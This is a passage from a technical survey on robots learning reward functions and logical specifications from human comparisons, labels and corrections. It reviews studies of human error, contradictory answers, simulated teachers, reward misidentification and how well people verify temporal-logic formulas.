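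There is good evidence that the assumption holds for scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Nihar Shah (not the Ameesh Shah of the specification paper), Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. Each task had 100 participants. Some gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph, and the others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger value.

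To measure both groups the same way, the researchers converted consecutive scores into comparisons and counted how often each group got the order wrong. Product taglines and search results have no correct order, so for those two tasks the researchers counted how often people disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
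| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

People compared items more accurately and faster than they scored them in all seven tasks. In principle, scores contain more information, since anyone can turn two scores into a comparison. But people evidently don't compare items by first scoring each one in their heads, because they would then make the same mistakes comparing as they do scoring.

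The times are for a whole task, not a single answer. If each item appeared in only one pair, people who compared items gave half as many answers as people who scored them. In the age task, a comparison would then take about 6 seconds and a score about 7, which is almost the same. In the spelling task, a comparison would still be faster, at 36 seconds against 66 for a score.

More accurate answers don't always give better estimates, because each comparison contains at most one bit. Nihar Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how well the best method could recover the true values of d items from n answers. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in a score, and c that of the noise in a comparison. The average squared error per item is then

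scores: d · s² / n

comparisons: at most (5/κ²) · d · c² / n

Here κ depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise, and is at most 1/4. The errors from comparisons and labels shrink at the same rate as answers accumulate, so the choice between the two depends only on the noise. Since 5/κ² is at least 80, the formula guarantees a smaller error for comparisons only when s is at least nine times c. The actual threshold may be far lower, because the corresponding lower bound is much smaller. When the researchers fitted these models to their data, comparisons gave better estimates in the tasks where comparing was accurate enough.

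They recommend a pilot that collects a few answers of each kind on items whose true values are known and measures the noise. To do the same with labels, designers could explain the drying rule to a group of users, have them label some routes and compare others, and record the time and the mistakes. That would replace the assumed cost ratio with a measured one.

### Watching two clips instead of one

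Judging a robot takes longer than judging a photograph, because the person has to watch the robot move. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a comparison requires watching two trajectories, while a rating requires only one.

Suppose each clip lasts 10 seconds and a person needs 3 seconds to choose between two of them. A comparison then takes 23 seconds. If the person also needs 3 seconds to decide on a label, a label takes 13 seconds, and the ratio of label time to comparison time is 0.57. The ratio would be 1 if the person thought about the label for 13 seconds, and 8 if they thought about it for almost three minutes. Comparing each clip with the previous one, as the exoskeleton wearers did with their walks, saves watching a second clip, but a ratio of 8 would still require more than a minute and a half of thought per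 label.

High ratios are more realistic when a label requires more than an opinion. Xu and colleagues give the example of materials science, where finding out whether a material is good enough means making and testing it, while an expert can quickly say which of two recipes looks more promising. A robot designer might face a similar situation if only a safety engineer could provide labels but any user could provide comparisons.

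The slowest comparisons in recent robot studies come from Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen, and expressed their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. Each person used three methods:

| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
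| Questionnaire on the preferred level of each setting | 4 min 10 s | all |
| Comments in their own words, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s | all |
| Comparisons of every pair of configurations | 30 min (the limit) | 41 of 153 |

All 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours at 44 seconds each. People also reported a lower workload for comments than for comparisons on every scale of the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about burdens such as mental demand, effort and frustration.

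The test put comparisons at a disadvantage because the researchers used every pair instead of choosing informative ones. At the same pace, the 12 comparisons that Ramella and colleagues used for a hip exoskeleton would take about nine minutes. The questionnaire also had an advantage over labels, since people could set the robot's speed directly instead of judging one trajectory after another. Shankar and colleagues did not compare how well the robot behaved under the three methods, so the quicker methods may have given worse results.

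Comparing groups of clips can produce more comparisons per minute than comparing pairs. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who worked with reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. They spent 21 minutes comparing pairs and another 21 minutes with a tool that let them sort clips into a better group and a worse one. The grouping tool produced 86.7% more comparisons on average. However, the program counts one judgment between two groups of five as five comparisons, so people did not make that many more decisions. They rated the pairwise tool as easier to use.

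### Effort and accuracy in robot studies

Answers can be quick but tiring, or easy but of little use to the program. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people teach a robot arm to serve a drink by comparing pairs of trajectories. For some pairs, people chose the better trajectory or answered "about equal". For others, they moved a slider to show how much better one was than the other. The two experiments had 18 and 14 participants, who each answered ten questions per method.

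The program predicted people's answers to ten further questions better with the slider than with the plain choice (p < 0.001). People also gave those further answers with a slider, which may have favoured that method. They found the plain choice slightly but consistently easier (p < 0.01), and there was no clear difference in how well they liked the robot's final trajectory.

Ratings may be easier still. Eight people in the study by Kharyal and colleagues each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated tasks, and chose how many grades to use. Their average workload was 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody in the study made comparisons, so it doesn't show which is easier. But Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people reported less mental effort when rating than when comparing, which is the opposite of the assumption in the specification papers.

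Kharyal and colleagues also tested their rating method against three comparison methods and an older rating method, using simulated answers. With the same number of answers, their method learned significantly faster than all four in three of six tasks. A person would have had to watch twice as many clips to give the comparisons as to give the ratings. However, the ratings had several grades, so each contained more information than a yes/no label.

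The effort of an absolute judgement also depends on how a person has to express it. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), 11 people without mobility limitations gave feedback while a robot arm touched their arm or abdomen. Describing the contact required significantly less mental workload than adjusting its magnitude with controls, and 10 of the 11 preferred describing it.

The timing of the question also affects how many yes/no labels people give. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates beside a robot in virtual reality and answer whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. The program prompted 21 of them after every third crate, while the other 23 could open the question whenever they liked. The prompted group gave an average of 9.2 labels and the other group 5.2, with no clear difference in workload or in time per answer.

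Prompting produced far more labels per person, but 93% of them were "yes", compared with 78% of the labels that people in the other group chose to give. At those rates, a prompted label contains at most 0.37 bits of information and an unprompted one at most 0.76. Taken at face value, these averages imply at most 3.4 bits per person from the prompted group and 4.0 from the other. The unprompted labels were also much closer to people's later ratings of how safe they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues note that the prompts came just as a delivery was finished, which may have put people in a positive mood, and that the robot always stopped before a collision, so the distance was in a sense always "enough".

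People make mistakes in comparisons even with expert knowledge and clear instructions. In the hopping study, the researchers told participants that moving forward mattered most and that height should break ties, but 12.8% of the pairwise answers disagreed with the task's reward function, as did 10.8% of those from the group tool. Not every disagreement is a mistake. Volunteers in the study by Cao and colleagues often preferred the robot clip with the lower reward, because a clip that scores well can look clumsy or roundabout. An error rate measured against a reward function may therefore overstate how often people make mistakes.

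A comparison also has to be more accurate than a label to give as much information. In the example with 16 candidates, suppose that a person comparing a and b is equally likely to prefer either when both are acceptable or both are unacceptable. If all answers are correct, a label on a gives 1 bit of information about the specification and the comparison gives 0.5. If one label in five is wrong, a label gives 0.28 bits. The comparison gives about the same, 0.27 bits, if the person prefers the unacceptable trajectory in one out of ten cases where only one is acceptable. In this example, people would have to make mistakes half as often when comparing as when labelling for the two answers to be about equally informative, and the comparison would still take longer to watch.

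## Wrong and contradictory answers

A program that learns by elimination never restores a rejected candidate, so one wrong answer can permanently remove the true specification. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people comparing clips of video games made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. At those rates, a person who answers 20 questions has a 64% to 88% chance of making at least one mistake.

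A wrong label always rules out the true specification, but a wrong comparison does so only if it ranks an unacceptable trajectory equal to or above an acceptable one.

### Two kinds of contradiction

Shah and colleagues treat two things as signs of error: preferences that form a cycle, and a user's preference for a rejected trajectory over an accepted one. The four trajectories from the earlier example can illustrate both. The true specification rejects a (water, recharge) and b (dryer, water, recharge), and accepts c (water, dryer, recharge) and d (plain, recharge).

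Suppose the user correctly says that trajectory b is better than a and c is better than b, but then mistakenly says that a is better than c. No ranking is consistent with all three answers. A program can find such contradictions by drawing an arrow from each worse trajectory to the better one and looking for cycles. Ties can also create contradictions, for example if the user says that a and b are equally good and b and c are equally good, but c is better than a.

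For the second kind, suppose the user labels c acceptable and b unacceptable, but prefers b to c because b is quicker. The preference requires φ(c) ≤ φ(b), but the labels require φ(c) = 1 and φ(b) = 0, so no specification fits all three answers.

Shah and colleagues suggest finding circles by following the arrows when a program stores the ranking explicitly. When learning automata, they rely on the SAT solver, which can miss a circle. The circular answers above require φ(a) ≤ φ(b) ≤ φ(c) ≤ φ(a), which holds whenever the three values are equal. The solver therefore reports no conflict and treats a, b and c as tied. This tie rules out 12 of the 16 candidates, including the true one.

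### Isolating the conflict

When a formula has no solution, a SAT solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the conditions that has no solution on its own. Tracing any conditions in the core that came from answers back to those answers shows which answers cannot all be true.

Suppose the user gives the three circular answers and then labels c acceptable and b unacceptable. The conflict follows in four steps:

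1. The user labelled c acceptable.
2. The user said a is better than c, so a must be acceptable.
3. The user said b is better than a, so b must be acceptable.
4. The user labelled b unacceptable.

These four answers form the core. The answer "c is better than b" is not part of the conflict, so the program can keep it. The program can drop the answers in the core, or show them to the user and ask for a correction. Dropping all four removes one false answer and three true ones, which the program may have to collect again.

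With automata, the formula may also have no solution because it allows too few states, and the program must rule this out before treating the answers as contradictory. If the task needs three states and the formula allows only two, every answer in the core may be correct. A large enough automaton can fit any labels, provided no trajectory has both a "yes" and a "no". The user's answers are therefore contradictory only if some trajectory has both labels, or if a chain of comparisons ranks an unacceptable trajectory above an acceptable one, as in the example.

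Shah and colleagues tested the repair on Tomita language 6, one of the seven small languages described earlier. A simulated teacher gave the wrong answer to a growing share of questions, and the program dropped the answers in each core. The program needed more questions as the share of wrong answers grew, because it kept discarding information.

This is a mild test because Language 6 is one of the easier Tomita languages. Language 7 takes nearly three times as many labels, so the same error rate would produce more wrong answers. The program also had equivalence checks to expose wrong proposals. The errors were random, and nobody tested whether users could correct the answers in a core.

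### What the core cannot show

A core shows which answers conflict, but not which one is false. In the example, any of the four answers could be the mistake. If a user prefers a fast but unacceptable route to a slow but acceptable one, all the answers may be sincere, and the user won't correct any of them when asked.

Other errors cause no conflict. Earlier, four labels showed that the drying rule needs at least three states. Suppose the user adds a fifth label, mistakenly marking "water, dryer, recharge" as unacceptable. A three-state automaton fits all five labels, but it forbids recharging after any contact with water, even if the robot has dried off.

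An equivalence check would show that this automaton is wrong, but might not expose the bad label. If the counterexample is "water, dryer, dryer, recharge", a rule that requires two visits to the dryer fits both answers. Asking about the original trajectory again could expose the mistake, but an elimination program would not normally repeat a question. Shah and colleagues suggest ending with some redundant questions from a test distribution, which would catch common errors more reliably than rare ones.

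### Other ways to treat conflicting answers

A program can look for the specification that satisfies as many answers as possible, instead of dropping a whole core. Karagulle and colleagues do this for comparisons, using weighted formulas. A program can also treat answers as noisy evidence and give each candidate a probability, instead of eliminating those that conflict with an answer.

The table shows both methods applied to the three circular comparisons and two labels. Trajectories a, b and c can each be acceptable or unacceptable, so there are eight possible classifications. The probabilities are calculated assuming that all eight are equally likely at first and that one label in ten is wrong. A person comparing an acceptable trajectory with an unacceptable one is assumed to prefer the unacceptable one a tenth of the time, and to choose at random when both are acceptable or both are unacceptable.

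| Acceptable among a, b and c | Answers it contradicts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| only c (the truth) | a is better than c | 35% |
| a and c | b is better than a | 35% |
| none | c is acceptable | 11% |
| all three | b is unacceptable | 11% |
| the other four classifications | two or more answers each | 9% in total |

Four classifications tie for satisfying the most answers. Two of them are equally probable, and more probable than the other two. Suppose the user now labels a unacceptable and labels c acceptable a second time. The true classification still contradicts one answer, while every other classification contradicts at least two, and the probability of the true one rises to 77%. Both methods can therefore recover from a mistake, but they need redundant questions, and the accuracy of the probabilities depends on the assumed error rates. The probability calculation also treats the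 second label on c as independent evidence, although a person may repeat the same mistake.

REMAP, Hsiung and colleagues' program, assumes a consistent teacher. It merges table entries that the teacher calls equal, so a wrong "equal" can spread through the table. In the earlier recharging example, suppose the teacher wrongly says that recharging once equals doing nothing. REMAP then uses the same unknown, u, for the empty sequence, a plain tile and a recharge. If the first counterexample shows that a recharge has the value 1 and the next shows that a plain tile has the value 0, no value of u fits both. The proof that REMAP finds the correct machine no longer applies.

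### Slips and systematic departures

A slip is a random mistake that a person would probably not repeat. If one answer in ten is a slip, asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to 2.8%, but takes three times the effort. A systematic error has a persistent cause, such as a preference for speed, so repeating the question only increases the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

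Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, measured how often people repeat their own answers. Forty-two people each compared 105 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans, and saw ten of the pairs again without being told. Those with a plain interface gave the same answer 79% of the time. The others used an interface that pointed out collisions and unusual features, showed varied pairs first and reminded people to rest after an inconsistent answer. They gave the same answer 89% of the time, but took 39% longer in total.

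If there were only two possible answers and every inconsistency came from independent slips, these figures would imply error rates of about 12% and 6%. People did not seem to notice the difference, as the two groups' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly. Some participants in Karagulle and colleagues' driving study also changed their answers when they saw the same pairs again.

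Some inconsistencies come from a change of mind rather than a slip. In interviews with 12 other people, Lyu and colleagues found that one participant had first considered it essential not to knock a can over, because the robot might be unable to pick it up afterwards. He changed his priorities after seeing the robot pick up a fallen can. His earlier and later answers could contradict each other even if each was sincere at the time. Another participant overlooked a minor collision between a can and the table.

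Beliefs about the robot can also shift people's answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. On the tiled floor, two people who want the same thing from the robot might disagree because one trusts its steering and prefers a short route beside the lava, while the other doesn't and prefers a detour.

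### Simulated errors

Researchers often test learning methods with simulated mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021) introduced a standard set, which applies to a simulated teacher that otherwise prefers the clip with the higher total reward:

| Error | How the simulated teacher answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it makes more mistakes on close pairs |
| Short memory | gives more weight to the end of each clip |
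| Flip | reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability |
| Skip | gives no answer if both clips are too poor |
| Tie | answers "equal" if the totals are close |

*RIME* (2024) says that two clips usually count as tied if their rewards differ by less than a tenth of the average reward for a clip of that length. In an elimination program, such a tie can remove the true specification. For example, two car trips that score 11.7 and 12.6 would count as tied even if the owner's cutoff is 12, which only the second trip meets.

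Flips are especially harmful to the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns almost no probability to mistakes on easy pairs. If one clip's reward is higher by 5, the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.7%. A flipped answer then adds 5.0 to the cross-entropy loss, about 750 times as much as a correct one. *B-Pref* tried treating every answer as only 95% certain, but the gains were marginal.

Cao and colleagues tested random choice and flips on a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The table shows how often the trained arm succeeded.

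| Reward | Random choice | 10% flipped | 15% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned from comparisons alone | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| rough hand-written reward plus correction | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| reward from a language model plus correction | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| reward from demonstrations plus correction | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The random-choice tests used a different base method and shorter training, so the first column isn't directly comparable with the other two. But raising the flip rate from 10% to 15% hurt every method, and a starting reward considerably reduced the harm. The effect of errors also depends on the task. In the 2018 Atari experiments, error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect on most games but significantly reduced performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

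### How people differ from simulated teachers

Most robotics research on learning from preferences uses simulated answers because human ones are expensive (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, 2026). Simulated answers can make a method look better or worse than it is. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that some existing methods did better with simulated answers than with human ones on easy tasks such as locomotion. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with simulated answers.

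Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared simulated answers with a crowd's answers for simulated standing, walking and running tasks. They found that simulated answers are a good substitute for human ones in some circumstances, and they consider them justified for developing methods. Training only on pairs where people largely agreed did not meaningfully improve results, so discarding disputed answers may not help much.

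Cao and colleagues' volunteers tended to reject a high-scoring clip if it looked clumsy. Adding random errors to a simulated teacher can't reproduce this tendency, because a teacher that chooses by Bradley–Terry probabilities, or flips fewer than half of its answers, is still more likely to choose the clip with the higher total reward in every pair. Repeated questions would therefore recover the task's reward from the simulated teacher, but not from the volunteers, who wanted something else. Cao and colleagues don't report how often volunteers rejected high-scoring clips for looking clumsy.

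### Learning from unclear answers

Some methods try to avoid questions that people can't answer clearly. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to represent each clip as a point, placing clips that people can tell apart far from each other and clips they can't tell apart close together. The program then favours pairs at distances where clear answers have been common.

This was compared with a method that asks about the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. For each method, human labellers gave 100 answers in each of three runs on a simulated walking task. They could skip unclear pairs.

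| | Mu and colleagues | Greatest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a clear answer | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Answers that matched the task's reward | 87.1% | 66.7% |
| Total reward of the trained walker | 420.8 | 265.9 |

Three runs is a small sample, and a method can match the task's reward without being right about what a person wants. The walker also scored far below the 830 it reached when trained on the true reward. A version that always chose the pairs most likely to be clear did worse in simulation, probably because the pairs were too similar to one another. Avoiding close pairs has a further drawback for learning a specification, because trajectories just above and just below the cutoff show where it is, even though they may be hard to tell apart.

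Zhu and colleagues address a systematic error in which a person supervising a robot intervenes too late. A distracted supervisor may allow behaviour as bad as the behaviour that prompts an intervention at another time, so a program can't assume that whatever came before an intervention was worse than what the person allowed. Their program therefore accounts for how much error the person was tolerating each time. For example, if someone intervened while tolerating an error of 5, and didn't intervene in another case while tolerating 3, the first behaviour must be worse, because its error was above 5 and the other's was at most 3. If the person was tolerating 8 in the second case, the error there could be anything up to 8, so the program draws no conclusion. In simulated environments, this method outperformed others that ignored the delays, but it depends on people reporting roughly how late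 they were.

Pooling answers from similar people can also reduce the effect of slips. Kim and colleagues adapted the five standard errors to yes/no labels and simulated 30 users, who each labelled only 50 or 100 clips. The errors altered 16% of the labels in one test and 28% in another. The program grouped users with similar preferences and learned one reward function per group. With three or five groups, it generally satisfied users better than with a single shared reward or a separate one for each person, and this largely held at both error levels. The simulated errors were independent, so one user's correct labels could offset another's mistakes. Pooling would not remove a systematic error that everyone in a group made.

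## Specifications that fit the answers but are wrong

A specification can agree with every answer and still be wrong, even if the user made no mistakes. The four labels that showed the drying rule needs three states are an example. The user called "plain", "plain, recharge" and "water" acceptable, and "water, recharge" unacceptable. At least three rules with three states fit those labels:

- the drying rule: after water, pass over a dryer before recharging
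- a lenient rule: don't step straight from water onto a recharging tile
- a strict rule: never recharge after touching water

The lenient rule lets a wet robot recharge once it has crossed one plain tile. A label on "water, dryer, recharge" would rule out the strict rule, but the lenient one still fits the answers until someone judges a trajectory such as "water, plain, recharge".

On some floors, that trajectory can't occur. If dryers and recharging tiles surround the pool, for example, a robot leaving the water always steps onto one or the other. The drying rule and the lenient rule then agree on every route it can take, so no number of answers about that floor can distinguish them.

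The true rule may also lie outside the set of candidates. Suppose a car's owner dislikes sudden braking, but the program searches only for limits on waiting time and distance from other cars. If the car brakes gently on every trip the owner judges, some pair of limits will fit all the answers. But if the braking varies, the answers may contradict every pair of limits, which reveals the problem.

A learned reward can also fail because a robot that maximises it may behave unlike anything people compared. Suppose a robot is feeding someone, and x is the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward is −|x|. A learned reward of −x ranks all positions in front of the face in the same order, so comparisons of those positions can't distinguish the two rewards. But a robot that maximises −x will move the spoon past the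 mouth. When the spoon is 20 centimetres past it, the learned reward is 20 and the true reward is −20.

### Accurate rewards and failed robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports nearly this error in a simulated feeding robot. It was the first systematic study of what it calls reward misidentification, in which a learned reward predicts new comparisons well but produces bad behaviour when a robot maximises it.

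Their three main tasks were moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they took a controller that already worked well and made it act at random for between none and all of the time. This gave 324 trajectories of widely varying quality. A simulated teacher compared all 52,326 pairs using the task's true reward. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and the researchers then trained a new controller to maximise it.

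| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing controller a higher score than the successful one, so poor training of the controllers does not explain the failures. In the feeding task, the failing controller scored 277 and the successful one 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129.

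The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Faster joint movement had coincided with slightly higher rewards in the compared trajectories, and by spinning the robot reached joint speeds far outside the range in those trajectories. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, because nearly all the compared trajectories had approached the mouth from the front.

More comparisons helped in only one of these tasks. When Tien and colleagues increased the number from 780 to 52,326, the success rate rose from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding, but only from 0% to 1.3% in scratching. In a simulated running task, the larger data sets produced a reward that roughly matched the true one, probably because the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed.

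They also tested several possible causes:

- **Distractor features.** The network could see joint angles and speeds, which had no effect on the true reward for reaching. Removing them improved the robot's behaviour drastically. It did not help in feeding, where the network had misused a feature that did matter.
- **Noise.** A teacher that chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities got less than 3% of comparisons wrong, but the resulting controllers were much worse. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed as high as with a perfect teacher.
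- **Hidden state.** When the network could not see the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food.
- **Complex features.** Scratching requires contact, movement and limited force together. The network had the measurements it needed but did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

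The distance between a learned reward and the true one also depends on which trajectories are used to measure it. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect answers when measured on the compared trajectories (0.136 against 0.165 on a standard measure). The reward learned from noisy answers was farther away when measured on the behaviour the robots reached during training (0.164 against 0.130).

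Two obvious remedies failed. A penalty for straying from the behaviour in the comparisons made the results worse, because the robot exploited the penalty too. After 50 rounds of collecting new comparisons from the robot's latest behaviour and retraining, the learned reward still predicted comparisons well, but the robot still behaved badly.

All the answers in this study came from programs, and no person would answer 52,326 comparisons. The neural networks could also use dozens of inputs. A linear reward with a few well-chosen features allows fewer such errors, though −x and −|x| show that they can occur with even one feature.

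### Separating features that occur together

Choosing better questions can help if the data contain some trajectories that separate the features. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied learning from a fixed collection of trajectories. They built six small grid tasks with misleading clues. In one, the robot had to fetch a key, and most keys in training were yellow. In others, it carried a glass of water that stopped rippling when the robot stood still, so calm water usually meant the robot had reached its goal.

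Chen and colleagues' program picks the most informative trajectory and finds its place in a single ranking of all those chosen so far, which yields many comparisons from a few answers. In a task with lava, it earned an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary comparison learning. It had the highest average in five of the six tasks. But they ran each test only five times and call the statistical evidence not particularly strong. Choosing individual pairs by information gain was often no better than ordinary comparison learning.

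If two features always occur together, no question drawn from the existing data can separate them. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested this case with a simulated arm that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test.

One remedy is to attach a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". The program represents trajectories and reasons as lists of numbers. It splits each trajectory's list into a part that aligns with the reason's list and a part that doesn't, and trains the reward so that the aligned part explains the person's choice.

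| Training for the picking task | Accuracy, same colours | Accuracy, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| comparisons on this task alone | 98.0% | 54.0% |
| comparisons on this task and a second one | 95.3% | 60.0% |
| the same two tasks, with reasons | 99.3% | 82.0% |

In the second task, the larger cube was always blue, so colour was a poor guide across the two tasks. This alone helped a little, so the rise from 60% to 82% is the fairest measure of what the reasons added. When the program worked from camera images, comparisons on the picking task alone gave 16.7% accuracy after the swap, far worse than guessing. Hwang and colleagues used simulated answers and reasons throughout, whereas people may give vague reasons, or reasons that don't match what swayed them.

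Changing the scene separates the features directly. *CRED* draws several rewards that fit the answers so far, finds the best trajectory under each, and searches for an environment in which comparing two of these trajectories would be most informative. For a delivery robot, it might change a stretch of road from grass to gravel. In the 25-person user study, the learned reward for this task had a median correlation of 0.78 with the true reward, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for the two other methods. *CRED* also demonstrates the learned rewards on physical robots.

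*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets the person edit the scene instead of correcting the robot. The researchers plan to study how people choose between editing and correcting. Demonstrations have a similar gap. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that the robot can't tell whether the person is indifferent to a feature or has neglected it.

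### A test on a real arm

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) tests on a physical robot arm whether examples of failure improve a learned reward. It starts with Robometer, an existing model that estimates how much of a task a robot has completed, and uses those estimates to train a controller further on three tasks.

With the original model, the success rate for stacking cups fell from 45% to 5% after training. The scene contained cups that were already stacked, and the model estimated the task was about half done before the robot had moved anything. It also scored a failed pouring attempt 0.77 because the cup had moved in the right way, while a person had scored the attempt 0.4.

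The researchers then adapted the model with failures from one of four sources: an operator guiding the arm by hand, the controller's own attempts, videos of people failing at the task, and simulation. Average success across the three tasks was 40% with the original model and between 60% and 73% with the adapted ones. Hand-guided failures gave the best average, but human videos and simulations, which are easier to collect, did nearly as well.

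These failures were labeled with scores for partial success instead of comparisons, and a person also told the robot whether each training attempt had succeeded. Each task had only 20 trials, so small differences between sources mean little. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also tested the models on 250 recorded attempts, but the results only loosely predicted how well the robot would do after training. For pouring, the model adapted with simulated failures gave a failed attempt nearly the same score as the original model did, yet it raised the success rate from 35% to 60%.

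### Do explicit specifications escape the problem?

The lenient rule shows that an automaton can also fit the answers for the wrong reason. Examples from experiments are Roy and Huang's wrong formulas, most of which 300 random trajectories did not rule out, and the overfitted Formula 1 formula.

One advantage of explicit specifications is that an engineer can combine them, so a mistake in one part need not affect the others. On the tiled floor, a wrong drying rule may let the robot recharge while wet, but the built-in rule still keeps it out of the lava.

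A program can also compare a learned automaton with a requirement the engineer already trusts. It runs the two automata side by side and looks for a sequence that the learned one accepts and the requirement rejects. If each has three states, there are at most nine combinations to search. For the lenient rule and the drying rule, the search would return "water, plain, recharge". A model checker can go through every state a controller can reach and prove that the controller obeys a specification, but the specification may still be wrong. Neither method can find a requirement that nobody has written down.

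The remaining advantage is that people can read the specification and notice what is wrong with it. Researchers often claim this for temporal logic. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called such specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

### People checking formulas

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win and, if not, whether no plan could meet it or some plans that met it would lose. The specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree.

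People were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the errors.

They also approved specifications more often than not, both when the specification was valid and when it allowed a losing plan. The researchers suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For a safety specification, wrongly approving is worse than wrongly rejecting, because it lets a dangerous rule through.

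People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. The others were only very slightly less confident when wrong. Confidence therefore helps little in deciding whose approval to trust.

A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Each of 55 adults judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Before answering, two groups had to draw trajectories that were supposed to satisfy the specification. They had to draw three winning trajectories to call it valid, or one losing trajectory to call it invalid.

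| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| no drawing required | 62% | 20 min |
| drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 min |
| drawing, with a program checking each trajectory | 67% | 40 min |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, although drawing took nearly twice as long. The overall accuracy of 65% can't be compared directly with the earlier 45%, because guessing would give 50% here and the formulas were different. In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories violated the specification. Even drawing correct trajectories didn't guarantee a correct answer, because three winning examples don't show that a losing one is impossible.

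These formulas contained 43 to 97 symbols, and those in the first study contained 17 to 49. The drying rule is shorter, and an automaton with three states may be easier to check than either set of formulas, but neither study tested automata. Participants also had only one session with an unfamiliar game. Still, the results give little reason to rely on a user, or even an expert, to approve a learned formula by reading it.

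Software can help people check a formula by producing examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates trajectories for a formula, so that the writer can see where its meaning differs from what they intended. The researchers found it useful even though they were trained in logic. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people trajectories that only just satisfy a formula, which a program can identify by their small satisfaction margins.

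### Four checks on a finished specification

A user can test a learned specification in four ways, each of which can expose errors that the others miss. Suppose the program has returned either the lenient or the strict rule from the start of this section.

**Held-out comparisons.** The evaluator sets aside some of the user's comparisons during learning, then checks whether the learned rule conflicts with them. This takes little extra effort and catches overfitting. But a comparison conflicts with a rule only if the user ranks a trajectory the rule rejects as equal to or better than one it accepts, so a rule that accepts everything always passes. The lenient rule fails if the user prefers "water, recharge" to "water, plain, recharge", perhaps because it is shorter. It passes if the user compares "water, plain, recharge" only with acceptable routes.

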